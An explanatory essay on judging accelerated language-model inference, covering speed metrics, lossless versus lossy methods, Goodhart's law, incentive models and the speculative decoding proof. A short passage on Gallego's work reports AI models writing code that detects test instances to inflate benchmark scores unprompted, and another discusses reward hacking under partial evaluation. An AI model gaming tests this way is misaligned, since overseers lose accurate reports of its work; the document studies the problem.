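# Judging accelerated AI inference by speed alone: proxy metrics and output fidelity

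## What speed metrics measure and what they leave out

Inference is the process of running a trained AI model to produce output. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, inference is slow and expensive, and engineers have developed many ways to speed it up. They mostly report the gain in tokens per second or milliseconds per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Some of these methods leave the model's output unchanged, some alter it slightly, and some damage it, but readers can't tell which from the speed alone.

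A doubling in a model's speed therefore does not show whether its output still matches what the original model would have produced, or whether that output is any good. Answering either question takes some knowledge of how these models generate text, because the mechanism that makes them slow also determines which shortcuts are available.

### How a language model generates text

Given a sequence of tokens, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A sampling step picks one token according to those probabilities, the software appends it, and the model runs again on the longer sequence. The probability of a whole answer $x_1,\dots,x_n$ to a prompt $c$ is the product of the steps:

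$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid c, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Strictly speaking, a model's output is a probability distribution over possible texts, and each answer is one sample from it. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature zero, the sampler always picks the most probable next token.

Generation has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of the prompt together. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, explain that decode is memory-bound, meaning that memory speed limits it rather than arithmetic speed. For every token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language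 Models* (2026) points out that the chip uses the weights only once each time it fetches them, which leaves its arithmetic units idle. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights occupies 140 gigabytes, and according to *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026), the chip must read all 140 to generate a single token.

The chip also reads the attention cache (or KV cache), which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the length of the text. For DeepSeek R1, a model with 670 gigabytes of weights, *BOOST* (2026) puts the cache at one gigabyte per user for a context of about 32,000 tokens.

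Dividing the bytes read per token by the memory's bandwidth gives a lower limit on the time per token. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, compares real hardware with this limit. The weights of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, take up 16.06 gigabytes, and the memory of an Nvidia H100 chip delivers 3,350 gigabytes per second, so each token for a single user takes at least about 4.8 milliseconds. In Chen's measurements, the chip ran at only about 30 per cent of the speed this limit allows, or roughly 16 milliseconds per token. Part of the gap came from the time the host processor spends launching kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chip.

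### Throughput and latency

Throughput is work completed per unit of time. The engineering guide from Databricks, a data and AI company, defines it as the number of output tokens per second that a server generates across all users. Latency is the waiting time for one request, and its two main parts are time to first token and time per output token. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) defines time to first token as the time from when a request arrives to the first output token, including any time in a queue. Time per output token is the decode time divided by the number of tokens generated.

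A worked example by the engineer Finn, in *Inference Arithmetic*, shows how much these numbers can differ for one machine. Each prompt takes 36.6 milliseconds to process, each decode step takes 12.75 milliseconds, and 64 users each receive 1,024 tokens. Measured from the start of their own prefill, each user waits about 37 milliseconds for the first token and 13.1 seconds for the whole answer, which arrives at about 78 tokens per second. The server spends 2.3 seconds processing the 64 prompts and 13.1 seconds decoding, so it delivers 65,536 tokens in about 15.4 seconds, or 4,255 tokens per second. If it processes the prompts one after another, as the formula assumes, the last user waits 2.3 seconds for the first token.

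Servers achieve high throughput by batching, which uses one reading of the weights to produce tokens for many users at once. However, each user's tokens then arrive more slowly. Databricks gives the example of a server that handles 16 queries together instead of in turn. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models the same tradeoff as a frontier between the cost per token and the speed at which one user receives tokens. No single number therefore describes how fast a system is, and anyone who reports one has chosen whether to measure the server's total output or an individual user's wait.

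Average speed metrics can hide long waits. Agrawal and colleagues compare two requests, for 10 and 1,000 tokens, that each wait in a queue for 10 seconds and then receive a token every 20 milliseconds. Dividing total time by the number of tokens gives 1.02 seconds per token for the short request and 0.03 for the long one, although both users waited the same 10 seconds for output to begin. The paper uses cases like this to derive an eight-item checklist for evaluating inference systems, including fair baselines, realistic workloads and full latency distributions. No item covers output quality. That scope is defensible for a guide to measuring speed, but a system could satisfy the whole checklist while generating nonsense.

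### Lossless and lossy acceleration

An accelerated system is compared with its reference model, the unaccelerated model at its original precision. An acceleration method is lossless, or output-preserving, if it provably leaves the reference model's output distribution unchanged in exact arithmetic. A lossy method changes that distribution, by a little or a lot, and the change may or may not be harmful.

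Better scheduling and better kernels are mostly lossless. They group requests more efficiently or move less data without changing the mathematical function. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025), for instance, reports 33.7 per cent more throughput for a 1.3-billion-weight model from running several copies of it on one chip, so that one copy computes while another waits for memory. Some other systems techniques would cut latency but be lossy. For example, Ma and Patterson suggest that when a message between chips arrives late, the system might carry on with fake data or an earlier result, provided quality stays satisfactory.

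Speculative decoding is lossless in its standard form. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model checks them in one pass, so reading the large model's weights once can yield several tokens. An acceptance rule, proven to make the method lossless, determines which drafted tokens to keep. The speed gain is uneven. In a test by Agrawal and colleagues on the 70-billion-weight Llama-3, speculative decoding lowered the median time per output token by a factor of 1.3 but raised the time at the slow end, the 99th percentile, by a factor of 1.16.

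Quantization uses fewer bits to store the model's numbers or compute with them. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the weights to about a quarter of their size, so the chip has correspondingly less data to fetch. Quantization is lossy because rounding the numbers changes the model's output probabilities.

Early exit skips a model's remaining layers once an intermediate layer yields a confident prediction. The skipped layers might have changed that prediction, so early exit is lossy unless the full model then checks the token, as in speculative decoding.

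Attention cache compression stores the cache in fewer bits or discards the entries that seem least useful. This too is lossy, because the model computes later tokens from an altered record of earlier ones. How much the cache shrinks depends on the model. Agrawal and colleagues report that one method, DuoAttention, shrank it 2.55-fold on an older attention design and 1.67-fold on a newer one.

Chen's experiments include a lossless and a lossy speed-up measured in the same unit. On the H100, CUDA Graphs made decoding 1.26 times as fast by recording the sequence of kernels once and replaying it, which removes launch overhead without changing any kernel. On the cheaper L4 chip, a 4-bit version of the same 7-billion-weight model cut the time per step from 62.32 to 17.36 milliseconds, a factor of 3.59. Ranking the two by speed-up favors the 4-bit model, but the timings don't show that its weights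 are approximations. The size of a speed-up also doesn't indicate, even roughly, how much precision was lost. Two other 4-bit versions on the same chip gave up a similar number of bits but took 45.24 and 59.36 milliseconds per step, because their kernels suited the hardware less well.

### Fidelity and quality

Fidelity is how closely the accelerated system's output distribution matches the reference model's. Quality is how good the output is for its purpose, whether or not it matches the reference. The two are often correlated, which makes it easy to measure one and report the other.

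Model outputs can differ in wording and still be correct, even without deliberate acceleration. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which researchers asked a 235-billion-weight Qwen model 1,000 times to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman. The temperature was zero, so in principle every answer should have been the same, but they received 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. A word-for-word comparison would count the eight as failures, though hardly any reader would.

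The cause was rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects which digits they drop. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Kernels add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. The tiny difference that results can change which of two nearly equally probable tokens is chosen, and the texts differ from that point on.

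A "lossless" method is guaranteed to leave the output distribution unchanged only in exact arithmetic, and real chips round. Nor is identical text a reliable general test of fidelity, since an ordinary server can give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines wrote kernels that always add in the same order, and with them all thousand answers were identical. In a separate timing test on a smaller model, a batch of 1,000 requests took 42 to 55 seconds with such kernels, compared with 26 seconds with the standard software. The company had not put much effort into optimising the kernels, so the slowdown may shrink.

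An accelerated model can also match its reference model perfectly and still produce poor output. If the reference model gives the wrong birthplace in a third of its answers, a lossless acceleration will make the same error just as often. Two systems with the same output distribution have the same average score on any quality test that depends only on the output, including tests nobody has thought of yet. That guarantee is strong if the reference model is good enough, but of little use otherwise.

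### When speed becomes a target

Speed is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for what someone actually cares about. For AI inference, that is usually a useful answer at a tolerable price and wait. The best-known warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to the law to a paper Goodhart gave at the bank's conference in Sydney in July 1975. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) calls it a "jocular footnote" to the effect that when a government relies on an observed statistical regularity for control, the regularity will collapse.

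The joke came from a real case. At the Bank of England around 1970, Goodhart helped find a fairly stable relation between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used the finding as one argument for lifting its direct controls on credit. Within a couple of years the relation broke down for broad money, the measure the Bank preferred, though it held for a narrower measure. Goodhart attributes the breakdown to banks, which were now free to compete and bid for deposits in ways that did not appear in the old data. Such relations generally became less reliable across the developed countries in those years, but the one that broke down worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

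The usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), writing about the audit of universities and drawing on Keith Hoskin's work on accountability.

Discussions of speed metrics often confuse two failures, and Goodhart's law describes only one of them. The other is that a speed figure may not measure quality. Suppose an engineer moves a model to 4-bit weights so that it fits on a cheaper chip, then publishes the milliseconds per token without checking whether quality dropped. If it did, the speed did not cause the drop, and the remedy is to measure quality too.

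The other failure arises when someone optimises for speed. If a team tries a hundred configurations and ships the fastest, that configuration is more likely than one picked at random to have skipped computation that mattered, even if nobody intended it, because doing less computation is one of the easiest ways to be fast. Selecting for speed then helps to lower quality, and searching harder can lower it further. Formal work on proxies has tried to specify the conditions under which this happens.

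*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a study of hospitals that were judged on speed. English emergency departments in the 2000s had targets for waiting times, and some hospitals responded by cancelling scheduled operations to move staff into the emergency room, keeping patients queuing in ambulances, or putting stretchers in corridors and calling them beds. Official figures showed that 90 per cent of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey 69 per cent of patients reported this. The official figure no longer measured waiting times accurately, and care outside the target also suffered.

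This difference affects which checks are sufficient. Sisodia (2026), in *Toward Sustainable Distributed LLM Inference*, proposes counting only tokens that meet set limits on both latency and quality, because performance metrics alone "can reward waste". If the problem is only that a speed figure omits quality, this count is as good a remedy as its quality test. But once people compete on the new count, they optimise against that test too, and any aspect of quality it misses can get worse, as quality as a whole could when only speed was counted. Restricting the search to lossless methods avoids this problem, at least in exact arithmetic, because every candidate draws its answers from the same distribution, so picking the fastest cannot make them worse.

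## Theory: what happens when an incomplete measure is optimised

Economists and computer scientists have built several formal models of what happens to the things a target leaves out. These models make different assumptions, which determine how far each applies to a team trying to make a language model faster.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal. The four often occur together.

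Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. In the simplest model, the proxy $M$ equals the goal $G$ plus a random error, so selecting for a high $M$ also selects for positive errors. If an engineer times fifty configurations once each and keeps the fastest, part of the winner's lead is luck, and it will probably run slower in service than in the test. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, calculate the size of the effect when goal and error both follow a normal distribution. If the two are uncorrelated and true speeds have three times the variance of the timing errors, about three quarters of a very large measured lead is real, so the choice is still a good one.

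Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which anyone has observed the relationship between the measure and the goal. A team might see that going from 16 bits to 8 speeds a model up and barely changes its answers, and conclude that fewer bits are better. At 2 bits that conclusion may fail badly, and the results at 8 bits may give no warning of it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to extrapolation and notes that it is harder to anticipate than the regressional form, because the system's behaviour changes sharply.

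In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes on a proxy that was correlated with the goal but did not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may be correlated with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. In that case, padding an answer doesn't improve it. Speed can mislead in the same way. If a service's logs show that users rate quick answers highly, this may be because easy questions get answers that are both quick and correct. Cutting short the answers to hard questions would then make them quicker but no more likely to be correct.

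Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (2024) points out that a provider who charges a fixed price per token can raise its profit by secretly using a cheaper model, and customers may blame the worse answers on random sampling. If customers also choose providers by speed, a small, fast model both lowers the provider's costs and attracts customers. Paying only for successful tasks doesn't fully solve this, because a provider may still prefer a much cheaper model that succeeds some of the time (*Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, 2026).

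The harm done by selecting on a proxy depends heavily on how extreme the gap between proxy and goal can get. In the normally distributed case, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign, the goal keeps rising with the proxy even though the correlation between the two fades to zero among the top scores. They also construct a case where the gap has a heavy tail (enormous values are rare but not negligible) and large gaps go with low values of the goal. Selecting ever higher proxy scores then drives the expected goal down to its minimum. A program that exits before finishing its work, and so records a speed far beyond any honest optimisation, resembles this harmful case, while timing errors of a few per cent resemble the benign one.

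### Paying for the measured task

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, tried to explain why many employment contracts pay a fixed wage even when the employer could measure some of the work. In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks at a personal cost $C$, and the employer receives a benefit $B$. The employer sees only noisy signals of the effort and pays a wage that rises in proportion to them. The worker increases effort on each task until the extra pay for a little more effort equals the extra personal cost.

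Let task 1 be speed, which the employer measures perfectly, and task 2 quality, which the employer can't measure at all. If the worker does some of both, the best rate of pay for speed in this model is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on speed and on quality, respectively. $C_{12}$ measures how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and $C_{22}$ measures how quickly the marginal cost of quality work rises. The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the amount of quality work that each extra hour on speed displaces. If an hour on quality is worth twice an hour on speed, and each extra hour on speed displaces half an hour on quality, the right bonus for speed is zero; with more displacement, it is negative.

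How much the employer should pay for speed depends heavily on the sign of $C_{12}$. When the tasks are complements, so that work on one makes the other easier, the employer should pay more for speed than speed alone is worth. For example, a tool that compares outputs after every change may both speed up an engineer's experiments and reduce errors. The model therefore gives reason to fear speed bonuses only where speed and quality compete for the same hours.

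Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the model to home builders, whose contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. They assume that the job is worthless without some attention to things the owner can't measure, that all the builder's attention comes from one pool, and that the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. The best contract then has no bonus for timeliness, because any bonus would shift all the builder's attention to finishing on time. Commercial building contracts often do have such clauses, which the economists attribute to commercial buyers being better able to specify and monitor quality. By the same reasoning, a speed target for inference becomes safer as quality checks improve. Instead of changing the pay, an employer can also restrict what the worker may do, for example by allowing engineers to use only lossless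 methods.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI systems. Their agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, but its evaluation covers only some of them. The agent responds partly to the evaluation and partly to what its designer wants, and they prove that it puts too little effort into the uncovered dimensions. Suppose the designer values two dimensions equally, the evaluation scores only one of them, at its true value, and the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and the designer's wishes. If results grow with the square root of effort, the unscored dimension gets 20 per cent of the effort instead of 50, and total value falls by about 5 per cent.

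Wang and Huang's model assumes that every dimension draws on the same budget and that effort on one does nothing for another. These assumptions build in the conflict between dimensions that they then find, although they present their axioms as ones no alignment researcher should deny. They acknowledge that correlated dimensions would weaken the result. They also list cases where the model doesn't apply, including when an evaluation covers every dimension. They consider such an evaluation possible in formal verification but unrealistic for AI in general.

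### Objectives that omit an attribute

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when optimising an incomplete objective leaves people worse off than before. In their model, people value $L$ attributes of the world, but the objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but a shared constraint limits the attributes, and increasing any one of them brings the world closer to that limit. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The optimiser maximises the objective within these limits.

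Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its bound, the optimiser could lower it slightly, move the freed resources to a measured attribute and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

One of their examples is a system that recommends online content, with four attributes whose squares can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If no attribute can fall below zero and the objective counts only two of them, those two rise to about 7.1 each, the others fall to zero, and the total drops to about 14.1. A second theorem shows that losses are unlimited when an omitted attribute can fall far enough and pushing any attribute to an extreme eventually brings more loss than gain.

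For inference, the attributes are speed and quality, the objective counts only speed, and the shared resource is the work a chip does for each token. The number of bits per weight fits the theorem when reading the weights limits speed. *LazyWeights* (2026) gives a formula in which the time for one pass over the weights is the larger of the memory time and the arithmetic time, plus any time spent fetching weights that don't fit in memory. On one small board, the Nano, arithmetic was the limit, and reading fewer bytes saved little time. On such hardware, a speed target gives little reason to round the weights.

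Layers fit more generally, since skipping one removes both its reads and its arithmetic. Compute fits only in part, because some computing time, such as the launch overhead that Chen measured, adds nothing to quality, and better software can remove it without loss. This is consistent with the theorem, because a wasteful system starts well inside the constraint. Optimisation can use up that slack before it starts to reduce quality, so early gains in speed are weak evidence that later ones will be harmless.

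Two conditions fit less well. The second theorem requires that quality can fall without limit, but a model that produces nonsense has little further to fall. Wrong answers can, however, do harm beyond being useless. The other condition is that speed is optimised completely, which few teams do. The fastest possible system would return a token without reading the weights at all, and engineers who glance at its output will reject it. An automated search may lack this informal quality check.

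### From 4 bits to 3

If speed is the only target, a small gain is enough to favour a change that damages the output. An idealised calculation can treat time per token as proportional to the size of the weights, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* does for its upper limits on speed. Going from 4 bits per weight to 3 then cuts the time to three quarters, which raises speed by a third. For a 70-billion-weight model on a chip that reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, the limit rises from about 96 to 128 tokens per second.

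Under the assumption, going from 4 bits to 3 can make a model at most a third faster, and work that takes the same time at either precision reduces that gain. *Any-Rate* (2026) timed an 8-billion-weight Llama model on a consumer graphics card. With one existing quantization method, the layers that hold most of the weights took 5.14 milliseconds per token at 4 bits and 3.85 at 3 bits, almost exactly the ideal 4:3 ratio. Everything else took about 4 milliseconds in both cases, so the whole model became only about 16 per cent faster.

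The 3-bit version ranks higher on speed in either case, regardless of how rounding has affected its answers. The weights in that timing test were random numbers, because their values do not affect how long the kernels take. A model with random weights produces gibberish, but it would rank as high as a working one. *A Layer Importance Metric for Quantization Accounting for the Speed-Quality Trade-off* (2026) makes the related point that one can calculate token time for any bit width from the architecture and hardware specifications, without running the model.

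A user who cares only about the number of usable answers per second should take the step at the ideal speed-up if the share of usable answers falls by less than a quarter, and at the 16 per cent gain if it falls by less than about 14 per cent. Both limits apply only if a wrong answer does no harm beyond wasting time. Users for whom errors do more harm should accept a much smaller loss.

### Speed subject to a quality threshold

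The usual remedy is a quality gate, a minimum score that a system must reach before its speed counts. If $x$ is a configuration, $v(x)$ its speed and $q(x)$ its quality score, the problem becomes

$$\max_x\; v(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad q(x) \ge q_0$$

The gate prevents the worst outcomes, but it also lets the optimiser reduce quality to the threshold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem applies again, with the threshold $q_0$ as quality's lower bound. If the chosen configuration scored above $q_0$ and a small loss of quality could still make it faster, a faster configuration would also pass. The best configuration therefore scores exactly $q_0$. A gate at 99 per cent of the reference model's score will tend to produce systems that score 99 per cent, even if they replace a system that scored 99.8 per cent.

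The optimum may still be above the quality threshold if there are few options, as when the 4-bit version passes comfortably and the 3-bit version fails. *Any-Rate*, which also offers 2.5 and 3.5 bits, shows how finer steps can close that gap. The threshold also doesn't affect the choice when the fastest available configuration passes comfortably. And the test constrains only the quality it measures, so any quality it leaves out can still fall to its own lower bound.

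Noise makes the problem worse for systems close to the threshold. Suppose the gate requires 75 per cent on a test of 1,000 questions, and a configuration's true accuracy is 74 per cent. It will pass by luck about a quarter of the time. If a team tests ten such configurations and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is over 90 per cent. Errors on a shared set of questions are usually correlated, which lowers that figure, but repeated attempts still make it more likely that a configuration below the threshold will pass.

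### How far feedback can inflate a score

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, bounds this effect for developers who adapt to their results. A test draws $N$ instances at random and scores each on a scale of width $B$. The developer submits candidates one after another, and the answers that come back contain $k$ bits of information in total, where a single pass or fail is one bit. With probability at least $1-\beta$, no candidate's measured score exceeds its true average by more than

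$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

The proof counts the candidates the developer could produce. Each candidate depends only on the feedback so far, so $k$ bits of feedback allow at most about $2^{k+1}$ different candidates. A standard inequality limits the probability that random sampling raises a given candidate's measured score more than $r$ above its true score. Adding these probabilities limits the chance that this happens to any candidate. The proof makes no assumptions about the developer's skill or motives.

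For a single candidate fixed in advance and a quality test of 1,000 questions scored from 0 to 100, the same inequality allows an overstatement of about 4 points at 95 per cent confidence. After fifty rounds of pass-or-fail feedback, the bound is about 14 points. These are worst-case bounds, and a typical overstatement would be smaller. More detailed feedback weakens the guarantee quickly. Gallego's test setup had three instances per task and returned full numerical scores. For ten rounds, the bound was almost fifteen times the whole scale, which guarantees nothing. Reducing the bound to a tenth of the scale for the same search would take about 67,000 instances, or about 530 if each round returned only one bit.

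Gallego also proves that developers can achieve inflation at this rate, up to a constant factor, if their candidates can detect which kind of instance they are running on and behave differently on each. With 48 instances of 12 kinds, six yes-or-no comparisons are enough to raise the expected score by at least 3 points out of 100, and by 14 in simulation, with no change in true performance. A change of bit width gives a model no obvious way to detect a test question, but a kernel can read the batch size or prompt length and branch on it. The AI models in Gallego's experiments wrote such branches without being told to cheat.

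The attack is much less effective when candidate programs can recognise test instances only by particular values and the test draws from a very large set of values. For example, a program can exploit a benchmark that always uses the same three prompt lengths by treating those lengths specially, but it gains little from doing so if the benchmark draws from 100,000 possible lengths. The program can still treat broad ranges differently, such as all short prompts and all long ones.

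### When theory predicts no harm

Optimising an imperfect proxy is not always harmful. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents on proxy rewards in small artificial environments. Optimising harder eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3 per cent of their experiments. That share depends on the environments and rewards they sampled, so it is not an estimate for AI inference.

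Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the optimiser keeps every omitted attribute constant and the objective correctly measures the value of the rest, each gain in the objective is an equal gain in what people want. They consider this hard to do in general, because the omitted attributes may be numerous and unknown. Lossless acceleration avoids this difficulty because it provably leaves the output distribution, and so every property of the output, unchanged.

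The exchange central to the first theorem then can't happen, and the feedback bound on quality scores no longer matters, because the search can't change the true score. Optimisation can still worsen attributes outside the output. Speculative decoding, for example, needs memory for a draft model, and in the test by Agrawal and colleagues it lengthened the slowest waits, which would not show up in a target based only on median speed.

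## Theory: the proof that output is unchanged, and its limits

Speculative decoding is the standard example of lossless acceleration because its proof is short and assumes nothing about the draft model's quality. Two teams developed the method independently, one at Google Research (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022, *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*) and one at DeepMind (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023, *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*). The proof applies to exact probabilities, but a real server rounds the probabilities it computes, and its code may contain mistakes.

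### The acceptance rule

Once the draft model has proposed its tokens, the target model, which is also the reference model here, computes its own probabilities for all those positions in one pass. At any one position, let $p(x)$ be the probability that the target model gives to token $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the draft model gives it. The system draws $x$ from $q$ and keeps it with probability

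$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)$$

The system always keeps a token that the draft model proposes no more often than the target model would. If the draft model proposes a token twice as often as it should, the system keeps it half the time. After a rejection, the system throws away the later drafted tokens and draws a replacement from

$$p'(x) = \frac{\max(0,\ p(x)-q(x))}{\sum_{y}\max(0,\ p(y)-q(y))}$$

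This distribution covers only the tokens that the draft model proposes less often than the target model would. If the system accepts every drafted token, it draws one extra token from the target model's probabilities for the next position, which the same pass has already computed. Each pass therefore yields at least one token and at most one more than the number drafted.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, with target probabilities $p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and draft probabilities $q = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1)$. The system always keeps A and C, and keeps B with probability 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Accepted drafts therefore produce A 40 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent. In the remaining 20 per cent of cases, the system rejects B and replaces it. The replacement is always A, because only A has a higher probability under the target than under the draft. This brings A up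 to 60 per cent, so the output matches the target distribution exactly.

### Why the output follows the target model

The general proof follows the same steps. Token $x$ can reach the output in two ways. The first is as an accepted draft, with probability

$$q(x)\,\min\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right) = \min(p(x), q(x))$$

Summing this over all tokens gives the probability of acceptance, $\beta = \sum_x \min(p(x), q(x))$. The probability of rejection, $1-\beta$, equals $\sum_x \max(0, p(x)-q(x))$ because the target probabilities sum to 1. This sum is also the denominator of the replacement distribution.

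The second way is as a replacement. Its probability is the chance of a rejection times $p'(x)$, and since the denominator cancels, this leaves $\max(0, p(x)-q(x))$. Adding the two gives

$$\min(p(x), q(x)) + \max(0,\ p(x)-q(x)) = p(x)$$

Because this holds for any preceding text, it holds at every step, so every possible answer is exactly as likely as it would be without the draft model.

The argument works for any draft distribution $q$, so a poor draft model makes the system slower than a good one would, but doesn't make its answers worse. Leviathan and colleagues tried a bigram model, a table of which token tends to follow which, as the draft for an 11-billion-weight translation model. The system kept only about one drafted token in five, for a calculated speed-up of 1.25 times.

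When replacing a rejected token, a programmer could easily make the mistake of drawing from the target distribution $p$ itself. In the example, the output distribution would then be (0.52, 0.36, 0.12) instead of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The acceptance rate would still be 0.8 and the speed would be the same, so no timing test could reveal the mistake.

### Acceptance rate and speed

The acceptance rate also measures how close the two models are. For any two numbers, the absolute difference is their sum minus twice the smaller one, so the total variation distance is

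$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)| = 1 - \sum_x \min(p(x), q(x)) = 1 - \beta$$

In the example the distance is 0.2 and the acceptance rate 0.8.

To turn this into speed, Leviathan and colleagues assume that every drafted token has the same chance $\alpha$ of acceptance, independently of the others. If the draft model proposes $\gamma$ tokens, the expected number of tokens per pass of the target model is

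$$1 + \alpha + \alpha^2 + \dots + \alpha^\gamma = \frac{1-\alpha^{\gamma+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

The first token is certain, the second requires one acceptance, the third requires two, and so on. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and five drafted tokens, a pass yields 3.69 tokens on average. Longer drafts can raise this average to at most 5. Drafting also takes time, so if one run of the draft model takes 2 per cent as long as a run of the target model, drafting five tokens reduces the speed-up from 3.69 to about 3.35.

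*A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves that no rule that checks a single draft token by token can accept more tokens than the standard rule and still preserve the output. The reason is easiest to see at one position, where the system can't accept $x$ more often than the draft model proposes it, or more often than it should appear in the output. Accepted drafts of $x$ therefore have a probability of at most $\min(p(x), q(x))$, and the standard rule reaches that limit for every token.

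Other methods can accept candidates more often without changing the output. If the system draws a second candidate whenever it rejects the first, and checks it against the replacement distribution, the chance of rejecting both in the example is 0.12, compared with 0.2 for a single candidate. This takes extra computation because the target model has to score more candidates. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that judge a block of tokens together.

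### Relaxed rules

The other way to accept more tokens is to relax the rule. Leviathan and colleagues describe one version, in which the system multiplies $q(x)$ by a lenience factor $\ell$ between 0 and 1 before the comparison, so that it keeps a token with probability $\min(1, p(x)/(\ell q(x)))$. They reason that two models of the same design, trained on the same data, would differ slightly anyway, so some tolerance may be sensible. They calculate that a lenience of 0.5 raises the speed-up on a translation task from 2.5 times to 3.1 times, and 0.1 raises it to 5 times.

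A lenient rule still gives a weaker guarantee that no token becomes more than $1/\ell$ times as likely as it should be, so very rare tokens stay rare. But it sets no lower limit, so good tokens can become much less likely.

With a lenience of 0.5, the system in the example accepts every drafted token. B is the only token that the draft model proposes too often, and it now always passes because the large model's probability for it, 0.3, is more than half of the draft model's 0.5. The output distribution at every drafted position is then the draft model's own, (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The large model still scores every drafted token, but its scores no longer affect which ones appear.

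A second kind of relaxed rule is based on truncated sampling, which discards unlikely tokens before drawing one. Min-p sampling keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. This fraction is called the base. With a base of 0.3, the cutoff in the example is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so C drops out. Properly truncated sampling then rescales the target's probabilities for A and B, giving (0.67, 0.33, 0).

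The relaxed rule instead accepts any drafted token in the permitted set. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) shows that the output then follows the draft model's distribution, rescaled to that set. The target model therefore determines only which tokens may appear, while their proportions come from the draft model. In the example, the resulting distribution is (0.44, 0.56, 0), so the system produces B more often than A, even though A is twice as likely as B under the target model.

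The table compares these rules on the same numbers, along with a rule whose target is an equal mixture of the two models. The last column assumes five drafted tokens and the same probabilities at every position.

| Rule | Acceptance rate | Output (A, B, C) | Total variation distance | Tokens per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.80 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0 | 3.69 |
| Lenience 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.525, 0.375, 0.10 | 0.075 | 4.41 |
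| Equal mixture | 0.90 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.10 | 4.69 |
| Lenience 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.20 | 6.00 |
| Any token in the min-p set | 0.90 | 0.44, 0.56, 0 | 0.22 (from the truncated target) | 4.69 |

In the first four rows, the rejection rate and the distance from the target add up to 0.2, the distance between the draft and target models. Yin and colleagues prove that this is the best possible trade-off. For any rule at least as permissive as the standard one, the rejection rate plus the smallest achievable distance from the target equals the distance between the two models. *DIVERSED* (2026), which proposes a relaxed method, also concludes that fewer rejections necessarily bring more distortion.

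A relaxed rule can also do worse than this limit. The min-p rule in the last row rejects 10 per cent of drafts, and its output distribution is 0.22 from the truncated target. If the system replaced every rejected token with A instead of redrawing from the draft model, the acceptance rate would be the same, but the output distribution would be (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is 0.17 from the target.

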